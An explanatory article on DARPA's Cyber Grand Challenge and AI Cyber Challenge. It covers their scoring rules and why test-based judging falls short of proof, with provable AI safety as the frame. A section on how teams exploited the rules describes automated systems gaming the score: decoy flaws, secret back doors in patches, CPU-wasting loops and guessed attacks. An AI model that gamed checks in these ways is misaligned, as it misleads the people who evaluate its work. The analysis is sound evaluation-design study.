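# DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge as models for research on provable AI safety

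## What were the two DARPA contests, and what is the difference between testing and proof?

The Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) and the AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025, usually shortened to AIxCC) were public contests in which computer programs found and repaired security flaws in other programs without human intervention. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, ran both. Each competing program, which DARPA called a cyber reasoning system, had to find a flaw, demonstrate that it was real, and repair it without breaking the rest of the software.

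The organisers of both contests judged entries by testing them. They ran the submitted attacks and repaired programs and recorded the results. They did not require a mathematical proof that a repaired program was free of flaws. This matters because some researchers see the contests as a model for work on provable AI safety, which aims for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will and will not do.

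### The two contests

DARPA has offered prizes since Congress gave it the authority in 1999. Its best-known early contest was the Grand Challenge of March 2004, a race for driverless vehicles across the desert between California and Nevada. No vehicle finished the course, and the $1 million prize went unclaimed. A Stanford team won $2 million in the rerun of October 2005. In later contests, people hunted for weather balloons, reassembled shredded documents and built rescue robots, and several of these contests had no winner. The format is appealing because the agency states the result it wants and leaves the method open. According to DARPA (2015), Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, argued for a contest because nobody knew the best approach at the outset and a contest let the agency explore several at once.

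The Cyber Grand Challenge began with a kickoff event on 3 June 2014. Of the 104 teams that registered, 28 reached the qualifying event a year later, where each machine had 24 hours to work through 131 unfamiliar programs. Seven teams went on to the final, and DARPA gave each $750,000 to prepare. Three of the finalists had received DARPA funding from early on, and the other four had entered on an open track at their own expense.

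The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, alongside the hacker convention DEF CON. It lasted a little over nine hours, based on the start and end times in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, and the organisers divided it into 96 rounds. DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) lists prizes of $2 million for first place, $1 million for second and $750,000 for third. The Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure won with its system, Mayhem.

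Walker's team modelled the final on capture the flag, a game in which security experts defend their own copy of some software while attacking their rivals' copies. In the final, machines did both. Between rounds a machine could swap in a repaired version of a program, and it could launch an attack at a particular opponent. The organisers had commissioned new programs with deliberate flaws and supplied them as binaries, meaning machine code without the human-readable source. The binaries ran only on DECREE, an extension of the Linux operating system that DARPA built for the contest. DECREE was "incompatible with any other software in the world" (DARPA, 2014), so an attack that worked in the contest was useless outside it.

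The second contest was not isolated in this way. DARPA (2023) announced it on 9 August 2023, aiming to secure the open-source software that power grids, hospitals and banks depend on. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to give entrants access to their technology so that the new systems could use large language models, which did not exist in usable form in 2016. The Open Source Security Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, advised on the choice of challenges. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) joined as a partner and committed $20 million to prizes and to moving the tools into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

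Forty-two teams took part in the semifinal at DEF CON in August 2024, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest by a group that includes several competitors; DARPA (2024) wrote of "nearly 40" systems. Each system worked on the same five real projects, including the Linux kernel and the database engine SQLite3, into which the organisers had planted flaws. Seven teams advanced to the final, where their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on 53 challenges in C and Java. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The challenges came from working software such as curl, which transfers data between computers, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. Most of the flaws were synthetic, written in by the organisers, but a team could also score with a zero-day, a real flaw unknown to the software's maintainers. The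 teams did not attack one another.

DARPA named the winners on 8 August 2025. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million. The New York firm Trail of Bits won $3 million, and Theori, a team of US and South Korean researchers, won $1.5 million (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025). The seven finalists had already won $2 million each at the semifinal, and before that seven small companies had received $1 million each to build their entries. Those sums add up to the $29.5 million that DARPA advertised. Some accounts give $30.5 million, including Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, from a nonprofit that helped to report the real flaws afterwards. The organisers added $1.4 million at the end for teams that put their tools to work in real infrastructure software, but this does not explain the higher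 figure because it would bring the total to $30.9 million.

### A flaw in a few lines of code

A short C function illustrates most of what the contestants were doing. It should return the value at position `i` in a table of 256 entries, numbered 0 to 255, or 0 if there is no such position.

```c
char table[256];

char lookup(unsigned int key, unsigned int i) {
    if (key == 3141592653) return table[i];   /* shortcut, no check on i */
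    if (i < 256) return table[i];
    return 0;
}
```

The second line of the function body checks that `i` lies inside the table. The first line, a shortcut that a programmer might have added for maintenance and then forgotten, lacks that check. Anyone who calls the function with the key 3141592653 and the position 300 gets back whatever is stored in memory just past the table, which could be part of a password. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that an attacker can use. Missing bounds checks have long been a common source of vulnerabilities. The Heartbleed bug was a missing bounds check that left an estimated half a million secure servers open to data theft for nearly two and a half years, according to figures DARPA cited in 2016.

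The pair of numbers (3141592653, 300) is a proof of vulnerability. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), an article on the scoring of the Cyber Grand Challenge by some of the people who designed it, describes this as an input or interaction that makes a program do something bad, such as crash or reveal sensitive information. The word "proof" is misleading here, because a proof of vulnerability is a demonstration rather than a mathematical proof. Anyone can run the input and watch the program misbehave, which conclusively establishes that at least one bad input exists. It does not establish whether there are others, or whether a given repair deals with them.

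Running the bad input may not reveal the flaw, because a C program that reads past the end of a table often carries on with a wrong value instead of crashing. Testers therefore build the program with a sanitizer, extra instrumentation that checks for broken rules, such as a read outside the table, and stops the program with a report when it finds one. They also need a harness, because a function like `lookup` does not run by itself. The harness is a small program that takes raw data from a testing tool, turns it into arguments (say, the first four bytes into `key` and the next four into `i`) and calls the function. For the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defined a vulnerability as something that enabled a crash reachable through a harness.

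A machine can find the bad input in two standard ways. One is fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs and keeping those that reach new code or cause a crash, so that later inputs can build on them. A fuzzer that picked keys at random would hit the shortcut in `lookup` about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Real fuzzers have techniques for spotting a constant like this one, but those techniques can fail on a more complicated condition.

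Symbolic execution works with unknowns instead of concrete values. The tool follows the program line by line, writes down the condition for each branch, and passes the conditions to a solver. The solver is a program that either returns values satisfying all the conditions, reports that no such values exist, or stops without an answer. For `lookup`, the conditions would be that `key` equals 3141592653 and `i` is at least 256, and a solver returns an answer almost at once. In *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, produced by ForAllSecure, which won the 2016 contest, a speaker compares fuzzing to guessing very fast and symbolic execution to solving the equation.

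### What a test establishes and what a proof establishes

A patch is a change that should remove the vulnerability and keep everything else working. For `lookup` a good one moves the check to the top, after which the shortcut has no purpose:

```c
char lookup(unsigned int key, unsigned int i) {
    if (i >= 256) return 0;
    return table[i];
}
```

Suppose a judge wants to confirm the patch by testing. She reruns the attack with key 3141592653 and position 300, and the function now returns 0 and the sanitizer reports nothing. She then tries ordinary calls, such as positions 0, 17, 255 and 256 with a few different keys. Every answer is right, so the patch passes.

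Suppose a careless competitor had instead left the original function unchanged and added one line at the top that returns 0 if `i` equals 300. That patch also stops the known attack and gives the right answer on every ordinary call, but an attacker could still use position 301. The judge cannot distinguish the two patches with her tests, because a test shows only what the program does on the inputs somebody ran. In practice she would run more tests with a fuzzer, but she could not run them all. Two 32-bit numbers have about 18 billion billion combinations, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need about 585 years to try them all.

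A proof starts from a specification, which states precisely, in a formal language, what the program must or must not do. Here the specification could be that, for every `key` and every `i`, the function returns `table[i]` if `i` is below 256 and 0 otherwise, and never reads outside the table. The proof for the good patch has two cases.

- If `i` is 256 or more, the function returns 0 on its first line and never touches the table.
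- If `i` is below 256, the function goes on to read `table[i]`. An unsigned number cannot be negative, so the position lies between 0 and 255, which is inside the table, and the function returns the value there.

Every possible input falls under one of the cases, so the argument covers all 18 billion billion inputs without testing any of them. The same argument fails for the careless patch when the position is 301 and the special key is used, which reveals the flaw.

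For a program of any real size, a proof written in prose is about as likely to contain a mistake as the program is. A machine-checked proof avoids this problem. Its author writes every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a small trusted program, the proof checker, verifies each one. It doesn't matter whether the author is a careful mathematician, a student or a language model that often produces nonsense, because the checker rejects any proof with a bad step.

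The checker cannot determine whether the specification was the right one. If the specification for `lookup` had required only that the function never read outside the table, a useless function that always returned 0 would have met it, with a valid proof. The proof also assumes, for instance, that the compiler translates the code faithfully and that the table was filled with the right values.

Price and colleagues ran into the same problem in testing. They point out that a program that does nothing has perfect security, so they also had to measure whether a repaired program still did its job. They asked each contest program's author to write a generator that could produce thousands of test cases, each with the logic to check the response, and they describe the result as "an automatically checkable specification" of the program's behaviour. The phrase is fair, but it means less than it does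 in formal verification, because this kind of specification defines correct behaviour only on thousands of inputs. They explain that no analytic technique could list all of an application's exploitable flaws, so they treated security as relative and measured it by the attacks a program withstood.

### Why the contests interest people who want guarantees about AI

Developers mostly evaluate AI systems the way the judge evaluated the two patches, by running them on many inputs and checking the outputs. A system that behaved well on a million inputs may still fail on one that was not tested. Researchers in provable AI safety want a machine-checked proof that a system cannot do some specified harmful thing. Such a proof is relative to a world model, which is a formal description of the environment the system acts in.

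The DARPA contests appeal to researchers on provable AI safety first because of the judging. "Make software secure" is about as vague as "make AI safe", but DARPA's organisers turned it into a number that a computer could calculate. The designers of the Cyber Grand Challenge score ruled out all expert judgement because machines would submit far more than people could grade. A proof checker suits such a contest even better than a test suite, since it is usually fast and its verdict covers every input that the specification covers. Walker's argument for prizes plausibly applies too, because nobody yet knows which route to guarantees about AI systems will work, if any does.

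The analogy between the DARPA contests and AI safety is weakest in how failure is defined. DARPA's organisers had a nearly ready-made definition, since a sanitizer can detect a crash and hardly anyone disputes that software should not read memory it isn't allowed to read. No similar tool stops an AI system the moment it misleads a user or helps with something dangerous. To build one, somebody would first have to define those failures in a formal language.

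## How did the Cyber Grand Challenge turn security into a number?

A crash is easy to detect, but a contest also needs a ranking. Price and colleagues, who designed it, wanted a score that was automatic, fair, resistant to collusion and relevant to the real world. Fairness meant that teams could find and repair flaws by any method and would be judged only on what they submitted. Resisting collusion meant that teams gained nothing by secretly cooperating or by studying the scoring instead of the software. To make the score relevant to the real world, the designers penalised the things that put companies off security products, such as slowness.

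The last aim faced a theoretical problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever finish, and Henry Rice later extended the result to almost any question about what programs do. So no automatic judge can decide, for every program, whether it is secure. Mike Walker raised this problem in a November 2013 talk, whose slides DARPA (2014) published with the contest rules. He asked whether a contest was possible "when the answers required to name a victor are undecidable". His answer was "consensus evaluation", in which competitors test each other's work by trying to break it, as entrants do in programming contests such as TopCoder.

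Turing's and Rice's theorems only rule out a method that works on every program. A team can still prove something about one program and submit the proof to a checker, so a contest could in principle have required proofs. Walker's team asked for attacks instead. They declined to formally define a software flaw, saying this was outside the challenge's scope. They counted a flaw as proved when a competitor's input, sent over the network, caused an effect that the contest's instruments could detect.

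### Three factors multiplied together

A machine received a score for each program it looked after:

```
score = availability × security × evaluation
```

Availability measured whether a repaired program still did its job at a reasonable speed. Security measured how well the program withstood attacks. Evaluation measured whether the machine could mount a successful attack. The total score was the sum over all programs and, in the final, over all rounds.

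Price and colleagues multiplied the three factors to signal that all of them mattered equally and that a team could not win by excelling at only one. If they had added the factors, a machine could have replaced every program with one that did nothing and still received full marks for security. With multiplication, its availability of zero made the whole score zero. DARPA's brochure for spectators, *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, pictured the score as the volume of a box with one factor along each side.

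The factors did not have equal weight. Availability ranged from 0 to 1, while security and evaluation ranged from 1 to 2, except that security could fall to 0 in the qualifying event. A machine could therefore lose all its points on a program through a bad repair, but could at most double them with the best attack.

Availability was the lower of two numbers, functionality and performance. Functionality depended on how many of the authors' generated tests, which served as the contest's specification, a replacement passed. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016), the organisers ran at least 1,000 tests on each replacement program. Each test was a separate network conversation with the program that either passed or failed. The score fell faster than the pass rate, so breaking a few features lowered it sharply.

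The machines never received this specification. For some programs they had a recording of sample traffic, and for the rest they had to work out the intended behaviour from the machine code. In the final, the organisers sent rivals' attacks through the same channel as their own tests and hid where each connection came from, so that a machine could not respond correctly to the tests while blocking its rivals.

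The performance score depended on how much more memory, processor time and file space a replacement used than the reference program. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, a guide for competitors, explains the arithmetic. If the reference program used 100 units of processor time over all the tests and the replacement used 108, the overhead was 8%. In the qualifying event, an overhead of up to 10% carried no penalty, and an overhead of 100% reduced the score to zero. The final allowed only 5% without penalty. File size counted at a quarter of its increase, so a file could grow by 40% in the qualifying event and 20% in the final without penalty.

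The reference program was a version that a human expert had already repaired. When a competitor complained that the limits were unrealistically tight, DARPA replied that this comparison proved a good defence was possible. Price and colleagues describe the reference program as the original, unrepaired one, but both DARPA documents describe it as the repaired version.

### Scoring the qualifying event

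The machines did not fight each other in the qualifying event. For each program, a machine submitted one replacement and one proof of vulnerability, and the organisers then tested every replacement against two groups of attacks. The authors of the programs had written the reference attacks, at least one for each flaw they planted. The consensus attacks were the ones that the competing machines had submitted. The security factor was:

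```
security = 0                                if the replacement stopped no reference attack
security = 1 + (reference + consensus) / 2  otherwise
```

Here "reference" is the share of reference attacks that the replacement stopped, and "consensus" is 1 if it stopped all the competitors' attacks and 0 otherwise. Suppose an author planted two flaws and a machine repaired one, so that reference is 0.5. Security is then 1 + (0.5 + 1)/2 = 1.75 if no competitor's attack worked, and 1.25 if any did. A machine that repaired neither flaw scored 0 for the whole program, however good its own attack was.

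Evaluation was 2 if the machine's attack made the original program crash in a way that suggested corrupted memory, and 1 otherwise. The maximum score for one program was therefore 1 × 2 × 2 = 4.

A single successful attack from any competitor cost a team the same as a hundred would have, which looks crude. The reason was collusion. The event ran online and anyone eligible could register, so the designers worried about a team that entered under several names. DARPA published a list of four ways to cheat, all of which the scoring rules aimed to prevent:

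- A team could submit thousands of attacks that overflowed the same table with different contents and claim credit for each. Nobody could tell automatically whether two attacks used the same flaw, so the organisers accepted only one attack per program.
- A team could register "sock puppet" teams whose replacements contained flaws that only the holder of a secret key could trigger, and then earn points by "finding" them. The organisers therefore gave no extra credit for the number of replacements an attack broke.
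- The puppets could submit only attacks that the main team had already patched against, hoping that the organisers would add these to the reference set. The organisers kept competitors' attacks out of that set.
- The puppets could hide a key in all their attacks, and the main team's replacement could reject any input that contained the key. It would seem to resist many attacks without having repaired anything. For this reason the organisers did not weight security by the number of attacks a replacement stopped.

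DARPA also guarded against suspicion that it might pick the winners. Before the event, it published an encrypted list of five diagnostic programs that would not count towards the ranking, and released the key afterwards.

### Scoring the final

For the final, in which the machines attacked each other, the organisers changed the security factor to 2 if no rival's attack on a program succeeded in a given round and 1 if any did. Evaluation became 1 + x/6, where x was the number of its six rivals that the machine had successfully attacked through that program. A machine therefore earned credit for every replacement its attacks broke, a rule that would have encouraged puppet teams in the qualifying event. The risk was presumably much smaller with seven finalists whose systems DARPA had inspected in person.

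A crash alone no longer counted as a proof of vulnerability. The organisers accepted two types of proof, each representing a serious kind of real attack.

Type 1 was a controlled crash. A processor's instruction pointer holds the address of the next instruction to run, and a register is a small storage slot inside the processor. The attacker agreed on two values with the contest system in advance, then had to crash the program with one in the instruction pointer and the other in a register. The attacker had to control at least 20 bits of each, according to *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, slides by Davidson, who co-led the second-place team. An attacker who can do this can often go on to run their own code on the victim's computer.

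Type 2 was a leak, in which the attacker had to make the program reveal four consecutive bytes from a reserved area of memory. This area was at a fixed address, and the contest system filled it with new pseudorandom data each time the program started. Revealing the bytes stood in for stealing a password or an encryption key. The unpatched `lookup` function from the previous section would have allowed such a leak on the contest's 32-bit machines, because a large enough position `i` can reach any address in memory. An attacker could have collected the bytes in four calls.

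In one round, a machine might replace a program with a version that is slightly too slow, so its availability is 0.9. If no rival's attack succeeds and the machine's own attack works against three of the six rivals, it scores 0.9 × 2 × (1 + 3/6) = 2.7 for that program. A machine that does nothing and escapes attack scores 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. The organisers multiplied these numbers by 100, so the scoreboard would have shown 270 and 200.

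Price and colleagues compared four strategies under the two sets of rules. They assumed that a machine performed every task it attempted perfectly. For the final, they also assumed that it had only one rival, which did nothing. They left out the penalty for replacing a program.

| Strategy | Score in the qualifying event | Score in the final | Idle rival's score in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and defend | 4 | 4 | 1 |
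| Defend only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the qualifying event, a team that did nothing or only attacked scored zero. In the final, if a rival never attacked, doing nothing scored as well as defending perfectly, and a team that only attacked could earn full marks. Price and colleagues add that attacking alone works only if the victim cannot spot the attack in its network traffic, copy it and send it back.

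The change came from dropping the reference attacks. The designers expected teams to keep replacing their programs, and attacks prepared in advance were unlikely to work against the new versions. But without them, a team lost security points only when a rival exploited a flaw. In *the only winning move*, an analysis of the final's data, fuzyll (2016) calls this the weak point of the rules and asks how the organisers could test whether a machine repairs flaws without scoring it on the flaws they already knew about. fuzyll still thought the design was sound, because generic protections against attacks already existed and, on this reading, DARPA wanted machines that understood a flaw well enough to both exploit and repair it.

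The same change made security depend entirely on the skill of the other machines. Dailydave's *DARPA CGC Recap*, a post on a security mailing list, describes one exchange. A machine attacked a rival's service by placing its own code on the stack, a region of working memory, and running it there. The defender responded as fast as the rules allowed with a replacement that prevented code on the stack from running. The attacker then rebuilt its attack from fragments of code already in the program, and it worked again. Any round in which the first repair held would have counted as secure, although the underlying flaw was still there.

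### When was a repair worth its cost?

When a team replaced a program in the final, the service was down for the whole of the next round, which lasted at least four minutes, and scored zero. Because the score was a product, the team also lost whatever its attacks on that program would have earned in that round. During the downtime, the organisers gave rivals a copy of the new version to study, and it went live in the following round. The designers wanted to imitate the losses from taking a real service offline and to stop teams from constantly replacing their programs as a defence.

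Suppose a rival has a working attack on a service and uses it in every round. A defending machine that leaves the program alone scores 1 per round. If it installs a perfect repair, it scores 0 during the round of downtime and 2 in each round after that. Over the downtime and the n rounds that follow, leaving the program alone scores n + 1 and repairing it scores 2n, so the repair is better when n is greater than 1. DARPA had promised to keep every program in play for at least ten rounds, so promptly repairing a program under constant attack nearly always gave a higher total.

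An imperfect repair can take longer to catch up. With availability a, it earns 2an over n rounds, so n must exceed 1/(2a − 1). Two rounds are still enough at an availability of 0.9, but the machine needs six at 0.6 and never catches up at 0.5 or below.

If nobody attacks the service, a repair loses 2 points, because the machine scores 2n instead of 2(n + 1). If rivals would have broken into the unrepaired program in b of the n + 1 rounds, leaving it alone earns 2(n + 1) − b. A perfect repair beats this only when b is greater than 2, so repairing a program before anyone attacked it raised a machine's score only if rivals would otherwise have broken in during at least three rounds.

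This was usually a bad bet, since the competitors demonstrated a flaw in only 20 of the 82 programs. Price and colleagues conclude that teams would have scored higher by waiting for a successful attack before patching. Several teams did not wait. One replaced all but three of its programs whether or not anyone had attacked them, and another replaced about half. A third team waited, but its machine never replaced a program twice, even when the first replacement had an availability of zero, because the team had removed the relevant logic at the last minute.

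Davidson's slides estimate how many points defence gained or lost each team, on the scoreboard's hundredfold scale. All seven teams lost points on programs that nobody successfully attacked, from 477 for Mayhem to 27,971 for a system called Crspy, and all seven gained points on programs that somebody did. Only Mayhem and Davidson's own system, Xandra, came out ahead overall, by 8,372 and 1,630 points. A team could lose points for removing a real flaw if no rival had found it, so these figures don't show that the other five were bad at repairing software.

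### How teams exploited the rules

Some teams gained an advantage in ways that had little to do with finding or repairing flaws. One added a decoy to most of its replacement programs, a simple overflow that was easy to find and looked easy to exploit. The program reached the faulty code only if the processor instruction `cpuid` returned the value it returns in common analysis tools. It returned a different value on the contest's hardware, so the flaw could never be triggered there. Several rivals wasted attacks on it. Price and colleagues call the decoy an effective security countermeasure, which seems fair, since people who defend real networks also set traps.

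Several other teams hid working back doors in their replacements, flaws that only they knew how to use. They did so because every team could download its rivals' replacements and install them as its own, and some competitors had complained early on that others would copy their patches. Nobody installed a rival's replacement during the final, so the back doors did no damage. But a replacement with a secret back door still scored as perfectly secure as long as no rival discovered it, although no real user would accept such a patch.

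One team used its attacks to slow its rivals down. Once an attack had earned its points, it left the victim's program running an endless loop that only used up processor time. All of a team's services shared one computer, so the loop could lower the availability of programs the attack had not targeted. The designers had limited each machine to ten attacks per round on any one service of a rival, partly to keep teams from flooding rivals with traffic, but they had not anticipated this tactic. They did not measure how much the loops harmed the victims. They thought the tactic could work because at least two teams had badly slowed their own services by installing faulty replacements.

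Failed attacks also carried no penalty, so a few teams launched attacks even when they had none that worked. One machine guessed at the secret bytes of a Type 2 proof, and once it guessed right. Useless attacks could still help, because the rival had to analyse the extra traffic and might miss a real attack hidden in it. But at least twice, the guessing machine replaced a working attack with random guesses and stopped scoring.

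The designers also hoped that penalising memory and processor use would push teams towards small patches that corrected one flaw, rather than general protections for the whole program. Many teams used general protections anyway, and offset the overhead by stripping out padding that the organisers had added to the small programs. Some teams also made their replacement programs hard to study. After the qualifying event, a competitor reported that rivals' replacements had disrupted its analysis software and asked for protection from this in the final, but DARPA refused.

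### What the designers learned

Price and colleagues recommend looking for ways to exploit a scoring formula before anyone competes under it. They calculated what teams would earn if they did nothing, only attacked, only defended, or mixed the two. This led to the rule that a replacement program had to stop at least one reference attack in the qualifying event, and to the rule that a team lost a round for replacing a program in the final. The exercise did not remove every undesirable strategy, and they knowingly accepted that an idle machine would earn at least 1 point per program per round in the final.

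The designers also worked hard to ensure that rerunning a round with the same inputs would give the same scores. All the randomness in the game came from a generator with a known starting value, or seed. To prevent anyone from choosing a seed that favoured one team, DARPA computed it publicly from a phrase supplied by each finalist and one of its own, which it had committed to in advance by publishing an encoded version. Where a measurement still varied too much from run to run, the designers adjusted the scoring formula to limit its effect.

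Elapsed time was the most troublesome measurement. In the final, a team could filter the network traffic to its programs as well as replace them, and the designers timed each exchange from outside to penalise any delay. The programs ran so quickly that tiny variations in the operating system distorted the timings, and the organisers could not get repeatable results until they moved their entire infrastructure to a different operating system, FreeBSD. The measurement also discouraged filtering. Most teams avoided filters, some because they could not predict the penalty, and the few filters they used were very simple. The designers advise against scoring elapsed time.

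The Cyber Grand Challenge's designers worked by the maxim "you get what you measure", which they admit holds only if competitors know what is being measured. DARPA published the scoring formula but kept the measuring code secret, reasoning that no available technology could stop competitors from studying the code to defeat it. Teams could submit programs to practice events and see the scores, and before the final they could play against a test opponent. Some still misjudged how the organisers measured performance and prepared for the wrong thing. A contest that accepted proofs could avoid most of this conflict between openness and preventing cheating. Its organisers could publish the whole proof checker, because knowing how a correct checker works does not help anyone get a false proof past it. They would still have to watch for teams that exploited gaps in the specification.

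## How did the AI Cyber Challenge score work on real software?

DARPA commissioned the programs for the Cyber Grand Challenge, so the organisers could shape the software to suit the score. The AI Cyber Challenge used existing software whose maintainers had limited time. For the final, DARPA aimed to reward whatever would be most useful to maintainers and code contributors, and it modelled the tasks on ordinary events in a software project.

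The organisers were also more open about scoring. They shared the scripts for deciding whether two crashes came from the same flaw, and DARPA later released the code that computed the scores. Teams had three unscored practice rounds between April and June 2025, and the scored round opened on 26 June.

### The four tasks

In a full scan, a system received a whole repository, as if the developers had just published a new release, and looked for flaws anywhere a harness could reach. In a delta scan, it received a repository and a proposed change, and had to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. An exposed flaw could be in old code, as in DARPA's example of a configuration change that switches on a vulnerable part of the program. A crash counted only if it happened with the change and not without it. Zhang and colleagues count 16 full scans and 32 delta scans among the scored challenges,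 with 63 planted flaws in total. The other five challenges in the final had no harnesses and did not affect the scores.

The third task was to judge reports from static analysis tools, which examine code without running it and often raise false alarms. The organisers sent out 13 reports of possible flaws, of which eight were true and five were false. The reports came without a crashing input, and a system had to mark each one correct or incorrect and justify its verdict in writing.

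Finally, a system could submit a bundle, which stated that a particular proof of vulnerability, patch or report concerned the same flaw as another.

| Submission | Points if correct |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on a report | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | up to 7 |

Zhang and colleagues explain that the points reflect how much developer time a submission saves, or wastes if it is wrong. A patch earned more than a proof of vulnerability because it solves the problem, while the proof only shows the problem exists. A verdict earned least because it only judges someone else's claim. A correct bundle saves a maintainer from sorting out which findings belong together, and a wrong one misleads them.

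The value of a bundle depended on what it linked:

```
bundle = (proof points + patch points) / 2 + report bonus
```

The first term applied only if the bundle contained a proof and a patch. The report bonus was 3 points for linking a report to both a proof and a patch, 2 for linking it to a patch alone and 1 for linking it to a proof alone. If any link was wrong, the team lost the bundle's value instead of gaining it. Zhang and colleagues give the range as −7 to 7, but DARPA's formula sets the report bonus to zero for a wrong bundle, so the largest possible loss was 4 points. A team would lose that much by linking a good patch to a proof that the patch does not stop.

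When no report was involved, a team could earn at most 12 points for one flaw: 2 for the proof, 6 for the patch and 4 for the bundle. The bundle also required a patch, so a team that found a flaw but didn't patch it could earn at most 2 points for it.

A patch had to pass all the functional tests to score. The Cyber Grand Challenge had given partial credit for replacement programs that broke a few features, and had penalised slow replacements. In the AI Cyber Challenge final, teams lost no points for patches that slowed the program down. DARPA considered recognising patches with little effect on performance, but only through awards that did not affect the score.

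### Speed and accuracy

Proofs, patches and verdicts lost value over time:

```
time factor = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)
```

A patch was worth 6 points if submitted immediately and 3 if submitted at the deadline. The time penalty for verdicts ran from when the report arrived. Bundles had no separate time penalty, and teams could revise them until the deadline.

The organisers then multiplied a team's total on each challenge by an accuracy factor:

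```
accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)^4
r = accurate submissions / (accurate + inaccurate submissions)
```

A team lost 0.01% of its points at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50%, 13% at 40% and 66% at 10%. DARPA wanted to reward precision and to stop teams from submitting guesses in bulk to learn from the scoring system's responses. Zhang and colleagues describe the curve as a balance between letting teams explore new techniques and keeping their systems practical to use. The penalty applied to each challenge separately, so bad submissions on one did not reduce the points from another.

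A submission counted as inaccurate if it was:

- a proof that did not reproducibly crash the program
- a patch that failed to apply or build, or that repaired no known flaw
- a patch that the organisers passed over in favour of another from the same team
- a wrong or superseded verdict
- a wrong or duplicate bundle

Working duplicate proofs did not affect accuracy, and neither did patches that built successfully but failed the functional tests. DARPA reasoned that developers routinely revise a patch after automated tests fail, and that a system could not always run those tests itself.

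### A careful team and a reckless team

Suppose a challenge lasts 24 hours and contains two planted flaws, A and B. At the start, the organisers send a true report describing flaw A. A careful team makes four submissions, all correct:

| Submission | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability for A | 6 hours | 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 |
| Verdict that the report is correct | 6 hours | 1 × 0.875 = 0.875 |
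| Patch for A | 12 hours | 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 |
| Bundle linking all three | 12 hours | (1.75 + 4.5)/2 + 3 = 6.125 |

The team's accuracy is perfect, so it scores 13.25.

A reckless team does the same work on A. After six hours, it also submits six patches, without proofs, for places where it suspects a flaw. If one of these patches repairs B, the team earns 6 × 0.875 = 5.25 points, and the other five patches count as inaccurate.

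| Outcome | Accurate | Inaccurate | Points | Accuracy factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 4 | 0 | 13.25 | 1 | 13.25 |
| Reckless team, one guess works | 5 | 5 | 18.5 | 0.9375 | 17.34 |
| Reckless team, no guess works | 4 | 6 | 13.25 | 0.8704 | 11.53 |

The reckless team gains about 4.1 points if a guess works and loses about 1.7 if none does, so guessing is better if the chance that one of the six patches is good is above roughly 30%. Guessing on a larger scale is not worthwhile. With 36 guesses instead of six, the team would score about 7.7 if one worked and 4.6 if none did.

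The accuracy factor tolerated a moderate amount of guessing. A maintainer who had to read five useless patches to find a good one might have wanted a harsher penalty, and some formal verification contests penalize wrong answers much more severely.

### What DARPA changed after the semifinal

The semifinal in August 2024 had different rules, and Zhang and colleagues identify two flaws in them that the organisers corrected. One was that a team could score for patching a vulnerability only if it had proved that vulnerability itself. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), a team received an identifier for each vulnerability it proved, and every patch had to cite one. A system that was good at repairs but bad at finding vulnerabilities could therefore score little for its repairs. In the final, teams could submit a patch without a proof, and the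 organisers checked it against every vulnerability that they or any team had demonstrated.

The other flaw was the amount of engineering each project required. The organisers had packaged the semifinal projects in their own format, based on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. They warned teams not to assume everything would work as it did in OSS-Fuzz, and did not release all the projects beforehand. For the final they adopted OSS-Fuzz itself, so a system that followed its conventions could, in principle, build and test any of the 24 projects.

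DARPA also changed how it measured accuracy. In the semifinal, the penalty depended on the total number of rejected submissions across all projects, and duplicate proofs counted against a team. The semifinal also had a diversity multiplier, which could as much as double the score of a team that found and repaired many types of flaw. For the final, the organisers dropped this multiplier and the requirement that teams name the code change that had introduced each flaw.

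### Testing patches against every team's attacks

After each challenge in the final closed, the organisers combined all seven teams' working proofs of vulnerability with their own and grouped them by flaw. A patch could earn points for repairing a flaw only if it stopped every proof in that flaw's group. This was a version of the consensus evaluation that Walker had proposed in 2013.

In the semifinal, the organisers relied on their own hidden tests to catch patches like the careless one for `lookup`, which blocked only position 300. In the final, that patch would also have failed if any rival had submitted an attack at position 301. Trail of Bits, the company that finished second, explains in *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) that the change encouraged teams to fix the root cause of a flaw instead of filtering out one input.

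The strength of the test depended on how many people had found the flaw. DARPA's guide gives an example in which ten pooled proofs reduce to four flaws. Five of the proofs concern the same flaw, so a patch for it must stop all five. Another flaw has only one proof, submitted by a team rather than the organisers, so a patch for it would only have to stop that one input. Real, previously unknown flaws were the most likely to be tested this weakly, because the organisers had usually not prepared attacks for them.

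Some bad patches would stop any number of attacks. In a double-free flaw, a program releases the same piece of memory twice. Deleting every instruction that releases memory prevents this, but the program then keeps using more memory as it runs. DARPA prohibited such patches, along with any that hid a crash from the sanitizer. It also prohibited teams from finding the planted flaws by comparing a challenge with their own copy of the public source code. This shortcut did not exist in the Cyber Grand Challenge because its programs were new.

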